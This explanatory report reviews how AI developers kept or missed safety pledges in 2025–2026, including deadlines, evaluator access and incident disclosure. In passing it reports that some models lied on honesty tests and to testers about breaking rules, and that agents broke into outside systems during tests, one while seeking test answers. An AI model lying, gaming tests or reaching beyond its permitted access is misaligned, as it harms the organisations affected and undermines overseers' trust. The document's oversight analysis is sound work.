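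xAI's record shows how a company can keep extending a deadline. Its February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's research. xAI then set itself a new deadline of 10 May for the final version, which it also missed, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, 191 days after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after the company's own. In the meantime, xAI had released a major new model, Grok 4, without the usual safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

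Gallagher says xAI's finished framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with such models, because they can act on their own.

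### Safety reports published after release

Under the White House commitments, developers also had to publish a safety report for each major new model. These reports, often called model cards or system cards, describe what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what dangers the testing revealed. A report published weeks after the model's release gives other developers and researchers less time to prepare for those dangers.

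Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that one was on the way, but Google still hadn't published it a week later. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the system. Google said that it had tested Gemini before release, so the delay may have been in publishing the findings rather than in testing.

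By 2026 there were also disputes about whether a report was due at all. Google's framework called for new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. In February 2026, Google released a new version of its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that Google first said the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later said it had done additional tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

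OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this classification required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work independently for long periods. No outside body had the authority to decide who was right before the release.

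### The European code of practice

The European Commission published the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A company can sign the code to help show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission's power to fine their developers.

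The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models. One of its measures, which METR quotes in its December edition, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the full code that summer. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

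Companies' decisions on whether to sign the EU's AI code of practice are poor evidence of free-riding on safety. xAI accepted the chapter most relevant to safety information and rejected the other two. Meta refused to sign but was still bound by the EU's AI Act, so it couldn't avoid the whole burden by staying out. Signing doesn't prove diligence either. Mistral signed but had not published a safety framework by June 2026. That alone doesn't show a breach, because the code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but doesn't always require them to publish.

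### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent than Wang and colleagues' study and assesses nine developers using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F.

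The experts graded companies against absolute standards rather than against their rivals, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Developer | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D |
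| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

(The report's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C.)

The information-sharing grade covers much more than sharing safety findings. One of its ten indicators measures whether a company reports serious incidents to governments and peers. Others measure whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. A developer could therefore get a fairly good grade while sharing little with its rivals.

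The index is more informative about audit access. Reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers paid their outside testers, and others disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that outside testers finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

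The institute admits that it can't verify most of what companies tell it, or easily tell a careless company from a secretive one. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

### Twenty months to a sharing agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, with a mandate to set up secure ways to share safety information. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the launch.

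Legal work caused some of the delay. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what members could share and how to protect those that did. Members still shared some information during that time. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. We can't tell whether six competitors could have agreed sooner if the mandate had included a deadline.

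The agreement covers three kinds of information, and members probably find some easier to disclose than others:

- **Vulnerabilities** include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from. A developer that reports one may have to admit a weakness in its own product.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal or tamper with models. They are less embarrassing to report, since the wrongdoer is usually someone else.
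- **Capabilities of concern** include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Reporting one could reveal how advanced an unreleased model is.

None of the categories is specifically for accidents. A member could describe the flaw that caused an accident without saying that the accident happened.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update doesn't report how many warnings members sent, which companies sent them, how long they took or which flaws they helped to fix. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or two do most of the sharing.

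The Forum could safely publish a yearly count for each category, along with the typical time between discovering a problem and reporting it. These figures would show whether members mostly exchange news about outside attackers or also admit their own failures. If the Forum kept the companies' names confidential, outsiders would know that free-riding was happening but not which companies were responsible.

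The update also announced a trial of sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given by the Forum's director in June 2026, lists the same six members and no new participants. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not among them. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, only the four with the highest overall grades belong to the Forum. Membership may have improved their practices, or companies that already had large safety teams may have been more likely to join.

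In April 2026, the press reported that members had exchanged warnings about Chinese copies of their models. This exchange is easier to explain, because each warning protected the sender's own business as well as its competitors' and didn't require the sender to admit a mistake.

The exchange may also have helped safety. Meserole told Congress that a copied model gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. He also asked for clearer antitrust rules on what rivals may tell each other, especially about copying, although the Forum had said in February that its system ensured antitrust compliance. Companies may therefore still find the law uncertain, even with a signed agreement and legal advice.

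### Promises that depend on competitors

In most early safety frameworks, developers promised to stop developing or deploying models under certain conditions. Nine of the twelve policies that METR reviewed in December 2025 contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. A developer that stops alone bears the full burden while its rivals continue, and some developers have since made their promises depend on what their rivals do.

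In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

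The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the least careful developer can still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose six developers each have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and one drops to 4. If the other five all have a clause like OpenAI's, they can drop to 5 and still meet the condition. They would have to rely on their own judgement about overall risk to avoid doing so.

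Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026, it revised the policy, dropping the promise to pause unilaterally and saying instead that it would consider a pause in light of what competitors were doing.

Gallagher reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created strong pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other conclusion could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals kept building. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

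Karnofsky's argument implies that a strict promise can make a company's safety information less reliable, because a developer that must pause if it finds a danger has a reason not to look very hard. But outside evaluators could reduce this incentive without weakening the promise, provided the developer couldn't overrule them.

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate limits on their returns. Gallagher adds that companies were writing their own rules and judging their own compliance. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause.

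Kaplan's reasoning is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company that is level with its rival can't hold back the frontier by slowing down alone. But rivals also know better what to expect from a company whose promise is unconditional. As in the assurance game, rivals that believed Anthropic would pause had more reason to risk pausing themselves. A conditional promise gives them less assurance, particularly if their own promises depend on what Anthropic does.

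Anthropic's change also raises the question of whether it kept the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop models that they couldn't make safe enough. The promise made no exception for competition, but the commitments allowed a company to change its approach if it explained the change publicly. Anthropic gave its reasons, so it may have complied with the wording of the commitments despite abandoning their most demanding part.

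Making promises legally enforceable could make companies more cautious about what they promise. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. A company that wrote its strictest promises into the legal document could face penalties for breaking them, while a rival with vaguer promises would be at less risk of penalties.

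By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such offer required several well-resourced companies in different countries to stop at the same time, on terms they could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals didn't define what would start or end a pause. These offers resemble the matching promises in the theory of staged agreements, but they can't take effect until there are agreed terms and a way to check them.

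### Inferring motives from a compliance record

When a pledge has a deadline, outsiders can tell that a company was late, but seldom why. A developer that missed the Seoul deadline may have done so for reasons other than free-riding, such as having too few staff, disagreeing internally about the thresholds, or considering the framework unimportant. Inflection may simply have had little to write about, because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed.

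A late developer could also have waited to copy the frameworks that others had worked hard to write. Researchers could look for this by comparing late frameworks with earlier ones. Close similarities would suggest that the late developers benefited from the delay, although early and late developers might also have followed the same official guidance.

xAI missed two voluntary deadlines for its framework in 2025. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which xAI wrote to comply with SB 53, is dated 30 December, two days before the law took effect. The possibility of a fine may explain why xAI met this deadline, but the second document was also easier to finish on time because the company already had its August framework to work from.

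Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is better evidence about motive than a missed deadline, because it comes from the company and is unflattering to it. However, the account is about pausing, and a company unwilling to slow its own development might still be willing to warn others about a flaw.

The public record does not show what safety information any of these companies received from others or what they held back, so we cannot use it to establish that any of them was free-riding. Frameworks and model cards contain only what a developer chose to publish, and the Forum keeps its members' exchanges private.

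## The pledges of autumn 2026 and their deadlines

In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI developers made new safety pledges. Some companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. A few of the pledges have deadlines between December 2026 and the end of January 2027.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. AI systems had begun helping to build their own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that agents might go far beyond their assigned task. He didn't call for a halt. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment work.

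He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents and help assess models during training as well as afterwards.
2. **Coordination in democratic countries.** Developers agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
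3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. In the meantime, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that it can't use a slowdown to overtake.

Amodei expects companies to coordinate more easily once evaluators can verify what each is doing. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which an agreement to pace can collapse if firms can race undetected. At present, companies mostly report on themselves. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

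The plan's steps are in a sensible order, but in The Indian Express's account none of them has a date, and there is no rule for how many companies must admit evaluators before coordination begins.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from release instead. Withholding releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents responsible were internal.

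Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Meta was less visible. On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the companies' calls for embedded evaluators and linked to posts by the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but to none from Meta.

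The later steps depend on governments, whose first reactions were negative. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. For the time being, companies could carry out only the first step by themselves.

### Anthropic chooses Accenture

By early October, Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic says evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

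The choice of Accenture drew an objection because it also does business with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A damaging report could therefore cost Accenture its fee and hurt the joint business. This doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but US law restricts the other services an auditor may sell to a client, and no similar restriction applies here.

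Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would make the results easier for outsiders to trust.

Anthropic moved to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do so. In an assurance game, moving first can help by making the others more confident that they won't be acting alone. How much confidence they gain will depend on what Accenture is free to publish.

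### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, and each assessor has a different job:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let it assess the systems that monitor models.
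- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's own alignment tests during a six-week pilot that starts in early December.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, although it will publish some of what it learns.

These visits are much longer than the one that followed the Hugging Face attack. The outside investigators spent a total of six days on site for that visit, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

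The assessors still depend on OpenAI for access. Transluce will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem). It will also have transcripts from earlier training and selected internal tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

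Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. NPR reported that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence supports it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

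Transluce controls the text of its own report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI hasn't released. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's directors may learn a good deal that its competitors don't. The published report would do little to reassure a rival worried that OpenAI was racing in secret.

The published parts could still help other developers. A company that has never let in an evaluator could read about a weakness in OpenAI's tests and look for the same weakness in its own. OpenAI alone would bear the embarrassment and the work of hosting the assessors.

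### Whether the pilots fulfil Altman's promise

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but many safety researchers said that the agreements fell short. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read internal Slack messages, where an investigator might learn what worried staff.

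OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

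Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. He may hold a grievance, but he had relevant experience as the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce's statement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's is better evidence, because Transluce hopes for wider access next year and so has little reason to exaggerate OpenAI's shortcomings.

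The pilots therefore don't provide the access that Altman promised. It is less clear that OpenAI is late, because his promise had no known deadline and the company describes these agreements as a first phase. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, notes that OpenAI made them voluntarily, and hopes they will lead to the access Altman described. He also notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

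Starting with a limited pilot can be reasonable, because OpenAI can't take back what an assessor has learned, even if it withdraws the assessor's access. A few weeks of work would show whether the assessor keeps secrets before it sees more valuable ones. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they haven't agreed on the details. They could have specified what Transluce must do to earn that access. Without such a condition, OpenAI could offer one small pilot after another and never openly refuse to go further.

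Assessors will also learn little from access to staff if employees are afraid to speak. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three fired safety researchers, write that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that used to be normal. They are describing their own dispute with a former employer, but assessors could test the claim by asking staff in private, if OpenAI allows it.

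### The evaluators' minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI's announcement, with more than 100 signatories. Evaluators should:

- be independent, with no other significant commercial business with the developer and no payment that depends on what they find;
- come from several organisations with different expertise;
- be free to publish their methods, terms and findings, apart from temporary redactions to protect a short list of critical interests;
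- have protection against retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report;
- have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees.

As written, Anthropic's arrangement comes closest on access but does worst on independence. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic appears to be the kind of tie that the letter rules out. Anthropic also had only one named evaluator, although the pilots with non-profits could change that.

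OpenAI did better on variety by choosing four organisations. Transluce isn't accepting payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and a workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026, about four times its valuation that February. They didn't reach a deal, and Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers. A company that wants to sell its technology to the developer it is assessing has a reason to keep that developer happy. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

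The pilots clearly fall short of the conditions on access, and OpenAI's terms only partly meet those on publication. The assessors can describe the limits on their work, and Transluce can take its concerns directly to the board committee. But the letter would permit only temporary redactions, and OpenAI has barred Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models.

The evaluators also have an interest in these standards. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter in a personal capacity, and a rule against commercial ties would favour organisations like theirs over a consulting firm. Both organisations then accepted less access than the letter demands. They may have thought a limited pilot was better than none, but their acceptance also suggests that developers hold most of the bargaining power, since a developer can hire another assessor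 if one insists on the full conditions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies met officials on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, to set dates for some of the accord's milestones. The White House's statement, as reported by CNA, uses different wording for different duties.

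| Date | What each company should do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

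The last duty, the board's review, is only an aim. A company whose committee doesn't meet until March could say it had tried, whereas one without an auditor on 1 January would plainly have missed a deadline. This is unfortunate, because the review is the only duty on the list that involves checking whether a company has done the rest.

Even the firm duties leave companies a lot of discretion. A company can hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December and not let the auditor see anything until spring. It must announce its process for internal controls, but the reported terms don't require it to publish the auditor's name or the standards. The deadline for hiring the auditor is also a month before the deadline for the standards, so the auditor may at first have no agreed standards to audit against. That gap could be useful if the company lets the auditor help write them.

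It isn't clear whether companies can count their existing evaluators toward the accord. According to ITPro, OpenAI said that its assessments support its commitments under the accord. If Transluce's pilot starts in early December, it will end in mid-January. Six weeks of reviewing tests falls well short of monitoring the safety of models, though Apollo's four months come closer.

The White House statement, as CNA reported it, mentions no penalty for missing a date. Officials and journalists could ask a late company for an explanation, and the company might promise a new date, as xAI did in 2025. Falsely claiming to have met a deadline would be riskier. California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public, so a company that made such a claim could end up in court even though the accord has no legal force.

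The accord is only partly a staged agreement. Its dated milestones progress from hiring people to setting standards and reviewing compliance, but a company's January duties don't depend on whether it or any other signatory met the December ones. Still, the dates are close together and the same for all six signatories.

### A standards body without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to create an organisation that would write safety standards for the industry. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

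On 28 September, the body was still only planned. Unnamed people had told a reporter about a hoped-for launch date, so the companies would not be breaking a promise if they missed it.

The companies followed the model of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. By law, nearly every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. A government agency supervises FINRA. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Developers had no legal duty to join, so one that disliked the standards could stay out and still read them.

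The body could still fix some of the weaknesses in the other pledges. If it certified auditors, a developer would find it harder to hire one with a conflict of interest. If it defined an incident and set a reporting period, outsiders could tell when a report was late. But the reports did not set out what enforcement powers it would have, and the companies that write the standards would also have to meet them.

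### Rivals that test each other's models

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint. Each would be able to use an API, which lets outside software use a model, to probe the other's models for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the data from the tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI had tried a similar exchange in 2025. Anthropic's models were more likely to lie to testers about having broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. Each company therefore received embarrassing findings about its own models, which made the exchange fairly even.

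A binding agreement of this kind would be harder to exploit than a general pledge to share information. Each company would gain access to the other's models by giving access to its own, and could sue if its partner broke the contract. A competitor also has the expertise to find faults and, unlike a paid evaluator, doesn't depend on the other company for income. However, two rivals that feared retaliation might evaluate each other leniently.

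The talks covered only commercial models, so testing could come too late to prevent accidents during development. If the companies kept the results to themselves, the rest of the industry would learn nothing from them. The agreement could also attract the attention of competition authorities. It would be more promising if the companies added unreleased models after a few successful rounds of testing, but Mint's report mentions no such plan.

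### The Paris call

In November, six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies, according to BetaKit. The signatories agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings of danger and shut down systems that go wrong. They also promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to follow common technical standards.

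The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris call. Google and Meta had both joined the White House Accord, so their absence doesn't prove that they reject outside scrutiny. But the Paris call is broader because it includes a promise to shut down faulty systems. A developer that keeps this promise may lose customers to competitors that haven't made it, and two of the largest, Google and Meta, are outside the agreement.

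The call is still open to new endorsements, and BetaKit mentions no benefit reserved for signatories, so Google and Meta seem to lose little by waiting.

Joining also required fairly little. Mistral signed although, as of June 2026, it had not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions, and BetaKit noted that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce their commitments. The Paris call is therefore a statement of what the signatories are willing to do in principle. It could become the first stage of an agreement if they added a deadline for each to give access to its first independent tester.

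### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed cap

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic was due to begin pre-training its next flagship model in November but will now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he wanted stronger safeguards first.

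Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the lost time. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. It has also promised not to use any newly trained model for capabilities research during the first 14 days, though it may use it for safety work.

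By mid-2026, several developers had supported a joint slowdown, but none had offered to pause first. Anthropic's delay is a small exception, and a firm that cared only about not falling behind seems unlikely to choose it. But the delay also protects Anthropic's business, because the company is using the time to make its models harder to steal and to repair its systems, where it says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. We therefore can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have chosen for commercial reasons alone.

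Outsiders also can't easily check whether the company is keeping its pledge. They will see when the model is released, but not when pre-training began or what the smaller projects contributed. An embedded evaluator could confirm both, if Anthropic allowed it to publish the dates. That would be a good early test of Accenture's independence.

Amodei no longer relies on voluntary action. He wants laws that would require risk assessments before training, public reports of serious incidents, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on both AI self-improvement and the overall pace of development. Under one proposal, developers would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to improve its successors. Critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. Amodei says federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.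 In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic still pushes others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that the safety standards it hopes others will copy are far too low.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A developer would have to show it could control the risks at one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI's first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. According to UA.News, they did not offer a training delay to match Anthropic's.

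OpenAI proposes to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It promised to publish the results regularly. By 28 November, Mowshowitz had noted that OpenAI had released figures for its own models over time. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Until they agree on a method, one company can't use the figures to check whether another has stayed below a common limit.

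Of all the autumn proposals, this one most resembles a staged agreement, because each level depends on success at the previous one. But a developer's progress would depend on its own safeguards rather than on its rivals' actions. OpenAI also didn't say who would judge whether a developer had passed or what would happen to one that moved ahead without passing. Altman and Brockman recognised the problem of rivals when they called for common safety guidelines, because without them a careful company would lose out to a careless one.

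### Dates and checks compared

The table lists each pledge's first date and who could tell whether the companies had met it. "None known" means the companies had not announced a date in the terms described above.

| Pledge | Parties | First dated duty | Who can check it | Consequence of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic and Accenture | None known | The two companies | None stated |
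| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Give Transluce access from early December 2026 | The assessors, who can report limits on their access | None stated, but Transluce can complain to the board committee |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal team, external auditor and announced control process by 31 December 2026 | White House officials, and the public where companies disclose what they did | No penalty mentioned |
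| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | None, only a hoped-for launch by early 2027 | Anyone, once it launches | None |
| Tests of each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic | None known, since talks were still under way in September | Each company | A claim for breach of contract, if they sign |
| Paris call | Six countries and ten companies | None | Nobody named | No sanctions |
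| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | No pre-training of its next flagship model until January 2027 | Anthropic's staff, and evaluators if they have access | None stated for starting early |
| OpenAI's capability limits | OpenAI, which wants others to join | None known | Anyone can read the perplexity figures, but not compare companies reliably | None stated |

The White House Accord allows the clearest comparison between companies because all six have the same deadlines. A company that refused to name its auditor after the first deadline might still have complied, but its silence would give the other five no reason to trust it.

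Only the proposed tests between OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly make what each company receives depend on what it gives the other. Under the remaining pledges, a developer could miss its own deadline and still read the reports that its competitors' evaluators publish.

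## How long developers took to disclose incidents, and whether waiting paid

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or testing. Several of these cases have known dates, so they give a rough idea of how long developers keep incidents to themselves and whether those that wait do better.

### Five cases

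- **OpenAI and Hugging Face:** Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a test.
- **OpenAI and Medicare:** On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
- **Anthropic:** From April onwards, three of its models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet access.
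- **Google:** In May, its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a similar test.
- **Meta:** Its models also hacked real systems during tests before release.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
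| OpenAI, Medicare (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
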